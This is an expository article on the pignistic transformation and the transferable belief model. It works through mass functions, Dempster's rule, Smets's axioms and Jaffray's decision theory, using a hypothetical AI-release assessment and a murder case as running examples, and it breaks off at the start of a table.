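# The pignistic transformation: reducing belief functions to single probabilities for decisions

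## What can a belief function express that a single probability cannot?

The pignistic transformation turns a belief function into an ordinary probability distribution for making decisions. A belief function records how strongly the evidence supports each possible answer to a question. Unlike a probability distribution, it can give weight to a group of answers without dividing the weight among them. Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Philippe Smets developed the transferable belief model (TBM) from that theory. In his model, people reason with belief functions and convert them to a single probability distribution only when they have to choose. "Pignistic" comes from the Latin *pignus*, a bet.

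Suppose an assessor must advise a company on whether to release a new AI system. An evaluation team has tested the system and concluded that it will not cause a catastrophe. The assessor trusts the team only partly, because it may have designed its tests badly, in which case its conclusion is no evidence either way. This doubt weakens the support for "no catastrophe" without adding any support for "catastrophe", which leaves a gap in the evidence. A single probability cannot represent this gap, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1, so whatever the assessor withholds from one outcome goes to the other.

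Courts face the same difficulty. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) describes a court that dismisses a piece of exculpatory evidence and so has less reason to believe that the suspect is innocent, but no further indication of guilt.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which is true. This list is called the frame of discernment, or frame, and is usually written Ω. A mass function m assigns each set of outcomes a number from 0 to 1, and these numbers sum to 1. The mass m(A) is the part of the assessor's belief that supports the set A but, for lack of more specific information, does not support any smaller set within A. A set with positive mass is called a focal set.

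Two quantities follow for every event A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B), summing over all non-empty sets B that lie wholly inside A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B), summing over all sets B that overlap A

The belief Bel(A) is the support that the evidence already gives A. The plausibility Pl(A) is the most support A could reach, and it equals 1 − Bel(not A) when the empty set has no mass. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes belief as the probability that the evidence implies A, and plausibility as the probability that the evidence does not contradict A.

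On a frame with three outcomes, let m({a}) = 0.3, m({b, c}) = 0.5 and m({a, b, c}) = 0.2. Bel({b, c}) is 0.5, but Bel({b}) is 0 because no focal set lies inside {b}. Pl({b}) is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The evidence supports "b or c" fairly well but does not distinguish between b and c.

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, compares this way of counting with the Bayesian one in a murder case. A witness testifies that the killer is male. The juror gives the testimony a reliability of 0.7 and, before hearing it, had no more reason to suspect a man than a woman. The Bayesian calculation considers both possibilities about the witness:

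P(male) = 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85

In the belief-function analysis, the juror puts mass 0.7 on {male} and the other 0.3 on the whole frame {male, female}, since an unreliable witness's testimony gives no information about the killer's sex. So Bel(male) = 0.7 and Pl(male) = 1, while Bel(female) = 0 and Pl(female) = 0.3.

The 0.15 difference between the analyses comes entirely from the assumption that the odds are even if the testimony is worthless. Smets calls the 0.7 the justified component of the Bayesian figure and the 0.15 its random component. In his view, the random component would matter only if a random process had picked the murderer from a population that was half men. He adds that a court may not convict someone on the grounds that their group commits most crimes. This is a good point about courts, but it has much less force for a detective deciding whom to question first, who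 would be foolish to ignore what is known about killers in general.

The AI assessor is in the juror's position. Suppose that the team's finding of "no catastrophe" is 96 per cent reliable. (The figure is an invention and describes no actual system.) Martin (2010), in *Theory of belief functions*, gives the usual formula for discounting a source by its reliability: multiply every mass by the reliability and move the remainder to the whole frame. At face value the finding puts mass 1 on "no catastrophe". After the discount it gives

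m({no catastrophe}) = 0.96

m({no catastrophe, catastrophe}) = 0.04

The second number is the ignorance mass, which is assigned to the whole frame and so favours no outcome. Catastrophe has belief 0 and plausibility 0.04, while "no catastrophe" has belief 0.96 and plausibility 1.

A belief of 0 in a claim means only that there is no evidence for it, whereas a probability of 0 rules it out. Shafer gave an example in *Two Theories of Probability*, a paper for a 1978 meeting of philosophers of science. An elderly neighbour told him, with some hesitation, that his house had once been the office of a small quarry. Shafer gave the claim a belief of 0.2 and its denial a belief of 0, because he had no evidence for the denial, though he had not ruled it out.

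A Bayesian assessor can give a single probability of catastrophe for the AI system only by judging how likely catastrophe is if the evaluation is worthless. If that probability is q, the overall probability is 0.04 × q, which is 0.02 when q is one half and 0.00004 when q is one in a thousand. The evaluation supplies no value for q, and the belief function leaves it unspecified.

In this example, an unreliable evaluation is one that provides no information, which happens with probability 0.04. If a failed evaluation always gave the opposite of the truth, the 0.04 would be assigned to "catastrophe" instead. An assessor who derives reliability from a test's error rate therefore needs to know which kind of failure the rate measures.

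### Total ignorance and ordinary probability

A belief function can express total ignorance by putting all the mass on the whole frame, m(Ω) = 1, so that every outcome has belief 0 and plausibility 1. This is called the vacuous belief function. At the other extreme, every focal set contains a single outcome, so belief and plausibility are equal for every event and the belief function is an ordinary probability. Denœux also singles out the case of one focal set A smaller than the frame, which represents certain but imprecise information. The assessor knows that the truth is in A and nothing more.

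A probability of one third on each of three outcomes can be meant as a statement of ignorance or as a description of a fair three-way lottery, about which the assessor knows a great deal. Smets argues that no probability function can represent ignorance. In his example, three propositions labelled A, B and C are written on slips of paper. You know that exactly one is true but have not read any of them. By symmetry, you have the same belief, α, in each. Smets adds that you have no reason to believe C more or less than "A or B", so your belief in "A or B" is also α. A belief function must give "A or B" at least the sum of the beliefs in A and in B, so α must be at least 2α, which is possible only if α = 0. Probabilities would have to be one third for C and two thirds for "A or B", which breaks the requirement that the two beliefs be equal.

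The argument depends on the second requirement, which a Bayesian will reject because two slips out of three are a better bet than one. Smets can agree about the bet and still keep the requirement, because he holds that degrees of belief and betting odds differ. The puzzle will not persuade anyone who thinks they are the same.

### Combining evidence

Assessors seldom have only one source. Dempster's rule combines two mass functions from independent sources by intersecting their focal sets and multiplying their masses:

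m₁₂(C) = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B), summing over all pairs A, B whose intersection is C

If two independent witnesses with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ report the same event, the belief in it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, traces this rule to Bishop George Hooper in the seventeenth century. Under this rule, a second finding of "no catastrophe", with reliability 0.5, would raise the belief from 0.96 to 0.98.

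Now let the second source disagree. An outside tester warns that the system will cause a catastrophe, and the assessor gives the warning a reliability of 0.5. The rule multiplies each mass from the evaluation by each mass from the warning:

| | Warning: "catastrophe" (0.5) | Warning: whole frame (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation: "no catastrophe" (0.96) | empty set, 0.48 | "no catastrophe", 0.48 |
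| Evaluation: whole frame (0.04) | "catastrophe", 0.02 | whole frame, 0.02 |

The mass of 0.48 is on the empty set because no outcome is both a catastrophe and not one. Shafer's book does not allow mass there, so his version of the rule drops it and divides the remaining masses by 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. That leaves about 0.92 on "no catastrophe" and about 0.04 each on "catastrophe" and the whole frame. Smets keeps the 0.48. In his account, mass on the empty set can mean that the frame has left out the true outcome, or it can measure how far the sources contradict each other. The second meaning fits here, and there is a practical reason to keep the number visible, because after the division an assessor sees a belief of 0.92 in safety and no sign that the two sources flatly disagree.

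The rule also requires independent evidence, or "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" in Shafer's words. Combining the 0.96 finding with a copy of itself raises the belief in "no catastrophe" to 0.9984, even though the copy adds no evidence. Smets describes a less obvious case, in which one colleague has heard witnesses 1 and 2, another has heard witnesses 2 and 3, and whoever pools the colleagues' opinions counts witness 2 twice. Similarly, combining the findings of two evaluation teams that relied on the same flawed test would count that test twice.

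Conditioning is the case in which the new evidence is certain. When the assessor learns that the truth lies in A, they move each mass m(B) to the part of B inside A. This transfer gave the transferable belief model its name. In the murder case, suppose that the only male suspects are Phil and Tom. The testimony puts 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on the whole frame. Then the juror learns that Phil is innocent. The 0.7 moves to {Tom}, so the belief that Tom is guilty is now 0.7, although there was no evidence against him in particular.

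### Choosing, and what the numbers mean

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty uses probabilities. Each act has a consequence under each outcome, and each consequence has a utility, a number measuring how desirable it is. An act's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each multiplied by the probability of the outcome that produces it, and the rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few consistency conditions ranks the lotteries as if by expected utility for some utility function. Leonard Savage extended the argument to situations where the probabilities are not given in advance, though Denœux notes that critics have disputed his axioms.

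Suppose release is worth 1 if all goes well and −100 in a catastrophe, and holding the system back is worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected utility of release is (1 − p) − 100p, or 1 − 101p, which is positive only if p is below about 0.01. The assessor's belief in a catastrophe is 0 and its plausibility is 0.04, which are on either side of that threshold.

What the assessor may do next depends on how the two numbers are interpreted, and one interpretation is that they are bounds on a probability. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, began with an ordinary probability on one space and a mapping from each of its points to a set of points in another. In the release example, the first space has two points, "evaluation sound" with probability 0.96 and "evaluation worthless" with probability 0.04. The first maps to {no catastrophe}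 and the second to the whole frame. The lower probability of catastrophe is therefore 0 and the upper is 0.04, the same as its belief and plausibility. Dempster spoke of "bounds on degrees of knowledge", and many later writers have treated such numbers as limits on a probability that the assessor does not know exactly. Any probability that lies between Bel and Pl for every event is then a candidate. Denœux explains that dividing each focal set's mass among its members in all possible ways generates every candidate.

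On the other reading, 0.96 measures the strength of the evidence, and there is no hidden probability. Shafer recalls that he decided to reserve the word "probability" for objective chances and to build a separate theory of belief. He measures evidence by comparing it to the word of a witness who is reliable with a known probability, so the assessor's evidence for safety is as strong as the word of a witness who is reliable 96 times in 100. The probability describes the witness's reliability, and the catastrophe itself need not have one. Shafer grants that one can build a theory of lower bounds, as Peter Walley did, but calls it a different theory. Smets writes that a "serious confusion" between the two has poisoned the literature. Judea Pearl, a sharp critic of belief functions, tended to agree with Shafer in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that the family of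 candidate probabilities is "a purely mathematical construct".

The readings give different results once new evidence arrives. Before Phil's alibi, one candidate probability gives him 0.7, Tom 0 and a female killer 0.3. Once the alibi rules Phil out, this candidate gives the woman probability 1. Another candidate gives Tom 0.7 and Phil 0.3, and the alibi raises Tom's probability to 1. So an assessor who conditions every candidate separately ends up with bounds of 0 and 1 on Tom's guilt, whereas Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.7. The results differ because Dempster's rule assumes that Phil's alibi leaves the witness's testimony as reliable as before. If the witness may have had Phil in mind, the alibi discredits the testimony, and 0.7 is too high.

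On the first reading, the probability of catastrophe is an unknown value between 0 and 0.04, and the difficulty is to choose well without knowing it. On Shafer's and Smets' reading, the interval does not bound an unknown probability. An assessor who wants to use expected utility has to construct a probability, which Smets does by dividing the mass of each focal set equally among its members.

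## How does the transferable belief model produce one betting probability, and why that one?

In Smets's terms, a person holds and revises beliefs at the credal level (from the Latin *credo*, "I believe") and makes choices at the pignistic level. To choose, the person constructs a probability distribution called the pignistic or betting probability, BetP. *The transferable belief model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) describes the whole model in terms of these two levels.

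Bayesians use one probability distribution both to represent beliefs and to make decisions. They usually argue that if a person's bets fit no probability distribution, an opponent can offer them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, so a rational person must have such a distribution. Smets accepts this as a reason to use probabilities for decisions but not for beliefs, because the argument concerns bets, and people hold opinions on many questions they will never have to bet on.

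Keeping beliefs separate from betting probabilities makes an observable difference, although Smets grants that nobody can observe a belief directly and calls the study of beliefs without decisions useless. After new evidence, a person who kept the belief function will bet differently from one who kept only the probabilities. In the murder case, the juror had mass 0.7 on {Phil, Tom} and 0.3 on the whole frame {Phil, Tom, a woman}. Dividing each mass equally gives Phil and Tom 0.45 each and the woman 0.1. If the juror keeps only these probabilities and then learns that Phil is innocent, Tom's probability rises to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. If the juror has kept the belief function, the juror first updates the masses to 0.7 on {Tom} and 0.3 on {Tom, a woman}, and dividing these equally gives Tom 0.85.

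### Dividing each mass equally

The betting probability of an outcome ω is the total of the equal shares it receives from the focal sets that contain it:

BetP(ω) = Σ m(A) / [ |A| × (1 − m(∅)) ], summing over all sets A that contain ω

Here |A| is the number of outcomes in A, and m(∅) is the mass on the empty set. When m(∅) is 0, each share is m(A)/|A|. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes.

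In the release example, the mass of 0.96 on "no catastrophe" stays where it is. The ignorance mass of 0.04 covers two outcomes, so each gets 0.02:

BetP(no catastrophe) = 0.96 + 0.04/2 = 0.98

BetP(catastrophe) = 0.04/2 = 0.02

With release worth 1 or −100 as before, its expected utility is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02. Holding the system back has a utility of 0, so the assessor should advise against release.

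The factor 1 − m(∅) matters when sources contradict each other. After the outside tester's warning, the unnormalised masses were 0.48 on the empty set, 0.48 on "no catastrophe", 0.02 on "catastrophe" and 0.02 on the whole frame. Splitting the mass on the whole frame equally gives 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 for "catastrophe" and 0.48 + 0.01 = 0.49 for "no catastrophe". These add up to 0.52, which is 1 − m(∅), and dividing by it gives probabilities of about 0.06 and 0.94. Shafer's version of Dempster's rule leads to the same two numbers. Smets keeps the 0.48 on the empty set during reasoning, but the probability on which the assessor acts does not show it.

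With two outcomes and no conflict, the betting probability always lies halfway between belief and plausibility, but this is not true in general. Take the earlier masses of 0.3 on {a}, 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.2 on {a, b, c}:

BetP(a) = 0.3 + 0.2/3 = 0.367

BetP(b) = BetP(c) = 0.5/2 + 0.2/3 = 0.317

The belief in a is 0.3 and its plausibility is 0.5, so the midpoint is 0.4. Although the evidence supports "b or c" more strongly than a, a is the best single outcome to bet on, because the transformation splits the 0.5 assigned to "b or c" equally between b and c.

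Denœux rearranges the expected utility to show what the rule does to an act. When the empty set has no mass,

expected utility = Σ m(A) × (average utility of the outcomes in A)

He illustrates it with an investor who is choosing among stocks under three economic scenarios. The evidence puts 0.4 on scenario 1, 0.2 on {1, 2}, 0.1 on scenario 3 and 0.3 on all three. One stock pays 37, 25 or 23, depending on the scenario. Its average is 31 over {1, 2} and 28.3 over the whole frame, so its value is

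0.4 × 37 + 0.2 × 31 + 0.1 × 23 + 0.3 × 28.3 = 31.8

The betting probabilities of the scenarios are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which also give 31.8. The investor therefore treats the masses as ordinary chances and, within each focal set, uses Laplace's rule for choosing in total ignorance, which ranks acts by their plain average. The same rearrangement explains the decision against release. The set {no catastrophe, catastrophe} has an average utility of −49.5, so at mass 0.04 it contributes −1.98, which outweighs the 0.96 from the positive evidence.

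Denœux also notes that BetP is identical to the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing the money that a coalition of players earns. The players join one at a time, and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the earnings, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. Here the outcomes are the players, and a coalition A earns Bel(A). The mass m(A) counts towards belief only once every member of A has arrived, so it is credited to the last one to arrive. Each member is last in an equal share of the orders, so it receives m(A)/|A| on average, which is the betting formula. For outcome b above, the amounts added in the six orders are 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.317. In the release example there are only two orders, and catastrophe adds 0 in one and 0.04 in the other, the two ends of its interval.

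### Three axioms and a drink

The simplicity of equal division is a weak reason to base bets on it. Smets derives the rule from axioms, beginning with a story. You have two friends, G and J, who will toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You want to have the visitor's favourite drink ready, but you can buy only one of coke, wine and beer.

He gives no numbers, so suppose that your evidence about G puts 0.6 on {wine} and 0.4 on all three drinks. You know only that J will want coke or beer, which puts mass 1 on {coke, beer}. Each friend has an even chance of coming, so you could work out betting probabilities for each and average them. You could also form a single belief function about "the visitor" by averaging the masses for G and J. This gives 0.3 on {wine}, 0.5 on {coke, beer} and 0.2 on all three drinks, the same masses as in the example with a, b and c.

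| | Wine | Coke | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetP if G comes | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| BetP if J comes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 0.367 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| BetP from the visitor's masses | 0.367 | 0.317 | 0.317 |

Smets thinks it reasonable to require that both calculations agree, and he turns this into an axiom. Write Γ for the conversion from belief functions to probabilities. For any two belief functions on the same betting frame (the list of outcomes on which the agent places stakes) and any α between 0 and 1:

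Linearity: Γ(α Bel₁ + (1 − α) Bel₂) = α Γ(Bel₁) + (1 − α) Γ(Bel₂)

He adds two axioms, which he describes as technical and "hardly arguable":

Anonymity: relabelling the outcomes does not change the probabilities, apart from moving them to the new labels.

Impossible event: an impossible event has probability 0.

The derivation of the formula starts with a belief function that has all its mass on one set A. Outcomes outside A are impossible and get probability 0, so the probabilities of A's members sum to 1. Swapping any two members of A leaves the belief function unchanged, so by anonymity they must have equal probabilities, and each member gets 1/|A|. Every belief function is a mixture of these one-set belief functions, with the masses as weights. By linearity, the probability of ω is therefore the sum of m(A)/|A| over the sets A that contain ω.

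The impossible-event axiom excludes a rule that takes one per cent off every betting probability and spreads it evenly over the frame. That rule is linear and anonymous, but it gives impossible outcomes a positive probability. Anonymity excludes giving wine a double share of every set that contains it. Linearity excludes making each drink's probability proportional to its plausibility, which satisfies anonymity and the impossible-event axiom. Under that rule, averaging over the two friends gives wine 0.278, whereas working from the visitor's masses gives 0.263.

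The derivation, however, covers only belief functions with no mass on the empty set. Dividing by 1 − m(∅) is an extra rule for the rest, and it does not follow from the axioms. Suppose that reports about G conflict, so that 0.5 is on the empty set and 0.5 on {wine}, and that you are certain J wants beer. After the correction, the probability of wine is 1 if G comes and 0 if J comes, which averages to 0.5. If you average the masses first, you get 0.25 on the empty set, 0.25 on {wine} and 0.5 on {beer}, and the corrected probability of wine is 0.25/0.75, or one third. Linearity fails here because the two belief functions have different amounts of conflict. It is more sensible to correct for each friend before averaging, since contradictory reports about what G drinks don't affect whether G wins the toss.

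### What anonymity assumes

Anonymity brings in the principle of indifference, although it sounds like a rule about labels. Under this principle, outcomes that the evidence does not distinguish should have equal probabilities. Philosophers have argued over the principle since Laplace, so "hardly arguable" is too generous a description of anonymity.

An example from Jaffray and Wakker (1994) shows how strong the assumptions behind equal division are. At closing time, a television retailer is deciding whether to serve one last customer. He knows that 60 per cent of customers own a low-priced set, 30 per cent a medium-priced one and 10 per cent a high-priced one, and that people buy either in the price range they already own or in the one directly above. This gives 0.6 on {low, medium}, 0.3 on {medium, high} and 0.1 on {high}. Equal division gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25 for a low-,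 medium- and high-priced sale. The retailer gets these probabilities only by assuming that half of the owners of low-priced sets and half of the owners of medium-priced sets trade up, and he has no evidence for either figure. If customers seldom trade up, the true frequency of low-priced sales is close to 0.6, twice his betting probability.

The same thing happens with the witness in the murder case. Dividing the 0.3 on {male, female} equally gives BetP(male) = 0.85, the Bayesian's figure. The 0.15 that Smets refused to count as belief is added to the probability of male when the juror has to bet. In the release example, equal division amounts to setting q, the chance of a catastrophe if the evaluation is worthless, to one half. With no evaluation at all, the betting probability of catastrophe would be one half.

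A decent reply is that if the retailer had reason to think trading up was rare, he should have moved some mass from {low, medium} to {low}. Once all his evidence is in the belief function, any further preference for one member of a set would be arbitrary, and equal shares are at least not biased towards an outcome he happens to favour. This supports equal division over other fixed ways of dividing a set's mass, but it doesn't justify dividing the mass at all, which is probably what bothers an assessor who is uneasy about the 0.02.

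### Does linearity follow from expected utility?

Smets (2005) returned to the linearity axiom and argued that it is "not ad hoc but unavoidable" for anyone who accepts expected utility theory. Denœux also describes the argument as based on the principle of maximising expected utility. The argument is easiest to reconstruct with the two friends.

The value of buying wine before the toss depends on who wins. If G wins, it is the expected utility under the betting probability for G, and if J wins, it is the expected utility under the betting probability for J. The coin is fair, so the value before the toss is the average of the two. You can also calculate that value directly, using the betting probability that comes from your belief function about the visitor. Both calculations value the same act on the same information, so they should agree whatever the drinks are worth to you. If the utility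 is 1 when the visitor wants wine and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of buying wine is the probability that the visitor wants it. That probability must therefore be the average of the probabilities for G and J. The same reasoning applies to coke and beer, and to a coin with any known bias α, which gives the linearity axiom.

The argument assumes that your belief function before the toss is the average of your belief functions about the two friends. This is justified if a mass is the probability that the evidence supports a given set and nothing narrower, because masses then average by the ordinary rules of probability. It is also justified if you read Bel and Pl as bounds on an unknown probability. Jaffray (1989), in *Généralisation du critère de l'utilité espérée aux choix dans l'incertain régulier*, proved that the candidate probabilities for a mixture of two belief functions are exactly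 the mixtures of their candidate probabilities. He also gave an example of less regular bounds for which this fails. The averaging requires that the mixing be done by a known chance, such as a coin toss.

It also assumes that you value an act before the toss at the average of its values after the toss, which is the core of expected utility theory. Maurice Allais and later experimenters found that people often violate this assumption even when they know all the probabilities. According to Denœux, it has wide support as a standard for how people ought to choose under known risks, and Smets makes his claim only for those who accept it.

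The argument depends most on the assumption that, after the toss, every act is valued by its expected utility under one probability distribution, which is fixed by the belief function and is the same for all acts. A cautious buyer might instead value each focal set at its worst outcome. If the right drink is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, buying wine is worth 0.6 to this buyer if G comes, because the 0.6 on {wine} guarantees success and the 0.4 on all three drinks does not. It is worth 0 if J comes. Under the visitor's masses it is worth 0.3, the average of 0.6 and 0, so the cautious buyer passes the coin-toss test. But coke and beer are each worth 0 to this buyer, so the values of the three bets add up to 0.3, whereas under any probability distribution they would add up to 1.

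The argument shows that if there is a single betting probability, it must be linear in the belief function. It doesn't show that there must be one, which Smets justifies by the threat of sure loss. It also doesn't justify anonymity, because someone who always gives wine a double share of any set that contains it also bets consistently before and after the toss.

### Expected utility without a probability

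The cautious buyer is an instance of a general result by Jaffray. He began with a practical problem in which an engineer knows only that a component's failure probability lies between two limits, because the component could have come from batches of differing quality. The standard Bayesian method requires a probability distribution over the possible values of that failure probability, and Jaffray thought the choice of this distribution often looked purely arbitrary.

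His alternative was to apply the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern directly to belief functions. Every act, together with the evidence, produces a belief function over the consequences of the act. (His theorem also covers a somewhat wider class of lower bounds on probability.) An agent compares these belief functions much as a gambler compares lotteries, and the axioms are the familiar ones:

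Ordering means the agent can compare any two belief functions, and if they prefer f to g and g to h, they prefer f to h.

Independence means that if the agent prefers f to g, they also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h.

Continuity requires that if the agent prefers f to h and h to g, some mixture of f and g is better than h and another is worse.

The argument for independence is the same as for ordinary lotteries. Suppose you are choosing between two mixtures with the same second component, and an event of known probability decides whether you face the first component or the second. Then you only need to compare the first components. Jaffray needed his result about mixtures to show that this reasoning still works when the components are belief functions. He concluded that independence is neither more nor less justifiable for belief functions than for probabilities.

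His theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy the three axioms exactly when they rank belief functions by

V = Σ m(B) × V(B)

where V(B) is the value to the agent of knowing only that the consequence lies in the set B. When all focal sets contain a single consequence, this is ordinary expected utility. Otherwise the formula needs a value for each set, and the axioms do not fix how that value depends on the members of the set. The average is one possibility, and it gives the same ranking as equal division. The value of the worst member is another.

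Jaffray gives the example of a truck driver who has repaired his engine with a part taken at random from the manufacturer's stock. The part may be good, acceptable or inadequate, and he knows only that no more than half of the stock is of any one quality. At full speed, only a good part will last, so at least half of the parts would break down. This puts a mass of 0.5 on {breakdown} and 0.5 on {breakdown, on time}. At low speed, an acceptable part will last too, so at least half of the parts would get him there, but late. This puts a mass of 0.5 on {late} and 0.5 on {late, breakdown}.

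Suppose arriving on time is worth 1 to the driver, arriving late 0.3 and a breakdown 0. If he values each set at the average of its members, full speed is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and low speed is worth 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.225, so he drives fast. If he values each set at its worst member, full speed is worth 0 and low speed 0.15, so he drives slowly. He obeys all three axioms in both cases. This undermines any claim that rational choice, in the von Neumann and Morgenstern sense, requires converting the belief function into a probability first.

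Jaffray and Wakker reached the same formula from a weaker version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under the full principle, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. Jaffray and Wakker showed that in their approach to belief functions, this can hold only in the trivial case where the agent does not care which consequence occurs. The weaker version applies the principle only to events whose probability the agent knows. It can hold, and together with continuity it is equivalent to the formula.

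### The dominance axiom

An agent with N possible consequences must supply a value for every set of them, about 2ᴺ values in all, or about a thousand for ten consequences. Jaffray reduced this number with a fourth axiom, dominance. For two sets A and B, if the worst member of A is at least as good as the worst member of B, and the best member of A is at least as good as the best member of B, then the agent finds A at least as good as B. It follows that two sets with equally good worst members and equally good best members are equally good, whatever lies in between. The agent then needs a value only for each pair of worst and best consequences, about N²/2 in all.

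Equal division is ruled out if a set's value must depend only on its worst and best members. The sets of utilities {0, 9, 10} and {0, 1, 10} must then tie, because both have 0 as the worst member and 10 as the best. Equal division gives the first a value of 19/3 ≈ 6.33 and the second 11/3 ≈ 3.67.

Most people's first reaction is to side with equal division, since 9 is plainly better than 1. But "the consequence is 0, 9 or 10" does not tell the agent how many ways there are of getting each one. Jaffray justified his axiom by constructing acts that produce the sets. His own example used {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}, and the same construction works here. Let act X lead to {0, 9, 10} and act Y to {0, 1, 10}, and suppose that the agent knows nothing about which state of the world is the true one. The payoffs, state by state, could be either of these:

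| Number of states | X pays | Y pays | Act that is never worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 10 | X |
| Four | 0, 0, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 10, 10 | Y |

With three states, X is at least as good as Y in every state, so the agent should find X at least as good. With four states, the same reasoning favours Y. In both situations, the agent's belief function over consequences puts all its mass on {0, 9, 10} for X and on {0, 1, 10} for Y. If preferences depend only on these belief functions, both rankings must hold, so the two acts tie.

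The condition in the last sentence is a substantial assumption, which Jaffray and Wakker call the neutrality axiom: acts that generate the same belief function over consequences are equally good. They defend it by arguing that, in complete ignorance, the number of states in which something happens carries no information. They acknowledge that, in the situation with three states, the agent is indifferent between X and Y even though X pays more in the second state and the same in the others. They accept this to keep subjective guesses out of the analysis, and they point out that their agent never strictly prefers an act that is worse in some states and better in none.

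That claim does not hold for equal division over consequences. This method still gives X 6.33 and Y 3.67 in the four-state situation, where Y is never worse than X and is better in two states. The agent therefore strictly prefers the inferior act, which is a more serious failing than indifference.

A defender of BetP can avoid this by dividing the mass equally among the states of the world instead of among the consequences. With three states, X is still worth 6.33 and Y 3.67. With four states, X is worth 19/4 = 4.75 and Y 21/4 = 5.25. The better act now has the higher value in both cases. But the agent must give up neutrality, because the value of an act then depends on how many states lead to each of its consequences. Smets accepts this dependence and always writes BetP as a function of both the belief function and the betting frame.

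## Does the betting probability change with the way outcomes are listed?

The pignistic transformation divides the mass on each set equally among its outcomes, so the betting probability can change with how finely the outcomes are listed. The release example has two outcomes, "no catastrophe" and "catastrophe". Suppose a colleague with no new evidence splits "no catastrophe" into nine outcomes, such as a commercial success or a product that nobody buys. The mass of 0.96 now lies on the set of those nine outcomes, and the ignorance mass of 0.04 still lies on the whole frame, which has grown to ten outcomes. The betting probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.04/10 = 0.004, down from 0.02.

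Another colleague leaves "no catastrophe" whole and splits "catastrophe" into a cyberattack, an engineered pandemic and a loss of control over the system. Each of the four outcomes gets 0.01 of the ignorance mass, so the betting probability of catastrophe is 0.03. With i harmless and j catastrophic outcomes on the list,

BetP(catastrophe) = 0.04 × j / (i + j)

The belief in catastrophe is 0 on every list, because no focal set lies wholly inside the catastrophic outcomes. Its plausibility is always 0.04, because only the whole frame overlaps them. If every harmless kind is worth 1 and every catastrophe −100, the expected utility of release is as follows:

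| Harmless outcomes (i) | Catastrophic outcomes (j) | BetP(catastrophe) | Expected utility of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | −1.02 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.03 | −2.03 |

Equal division sets q, the chance of catastrophe if the evaluation is worthless, to j/(i + j), where the list contains i outcomes without a catastrophe and j with one. So q depends only on how the outcomes are listed. Holding the system back is worth 0, so splitting "no catastrophe" into four kinds lowers q enough to reverse the assessor's advice.

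Evidence theorists call this kind of splitting a refinement. In Smets's definition, each old outcome becomes one or more new outcomes, and each new outcome comes from exactly one old one. Smets gives the example of a machine that failed because one circuit broke. The circuit came from either factory A or factory B, which makes worse circuits. You then learn that A's circuits are green and B's are white or pink. Colour has nothing to do with failure, so your belief that the broken circuit is green must equal your earlier belief that it came from A. If a sensor then reports that the broken circuit is not pink, you still have no reason to change that belief.

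Unlike beliefs, betting probabilities can change with the way outcomes are listed. Suppose you assign a mass of 0.6 to {B} and 0.4 to {A, B}. On the frame of factories, A has a betting probability of 0.2. On the frame of colours, green gets a third of the 0.4, or 0.133. After the sensor's report, only green and white remain, and green returns to 0.2. The belief that the circuit came from A is 0 at every stage, and its plausibility is 0.4.

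### Two probabilities for one event

Smets used the dependence of betting probabilities on how outcomes are listed as an argument for his model. In his example, a guard in a power plant sees that two alarms are on. According to the manual, the first alarm means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so his belief function for each is vacuous, and his betting probability is 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. He then reads that circuit C is in state C1 exactly when circuit D is in state D1, so he has given the same event two different betting probabilities.

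Smets sees no problem here. Equivalent propositions must receive equal beliefs, and the guard's beliefs in C1 and D1 are both 0. His betting probabilities differ because the betting frames differ. A Bayesian guard who had started with 1/2 and 1/3 would have to change one of them, and Smets asks which one and why.

The Bayesian guard can answer that question if he has joint probabilities for the two circuits. If he treats the circuits as independent and the states of each as equally likely, each of the six combinations has probability 1/6. The manual rules out three of them and leaves C1 with D1, C2 with D2, and C2 with D3, each now with probability 1/3. The event therefore has probability 1/3 whether it is called C1 or D1, and the guard has one number to act on. Smets still has a point, because the guard has no evidence for the independence or for the starting values.

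The guard also needs a single probability to decide whether to shut down the plant. Suppose a shutdown is worthwhile only if the event has a probability above 0.4. He should shut the plant down if he reasons from circuit C and keep it running if he reasons from circuit D. If he bought a bet on C1 at the first price and sold the same bet on D1 at the second, he would also lose money whatever happened.

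### Life on Mars

In an example from Denœux, listing the outcomes differently changes the choice between investments. An investor must choose among four stocks and knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. Dividing probability equally, as Laplace's rule does, gives each scenario probability one third, so the stocks are ranked by average payoff.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average | Average with scenario 1 split in two |
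|---|---|---|---|---|---|
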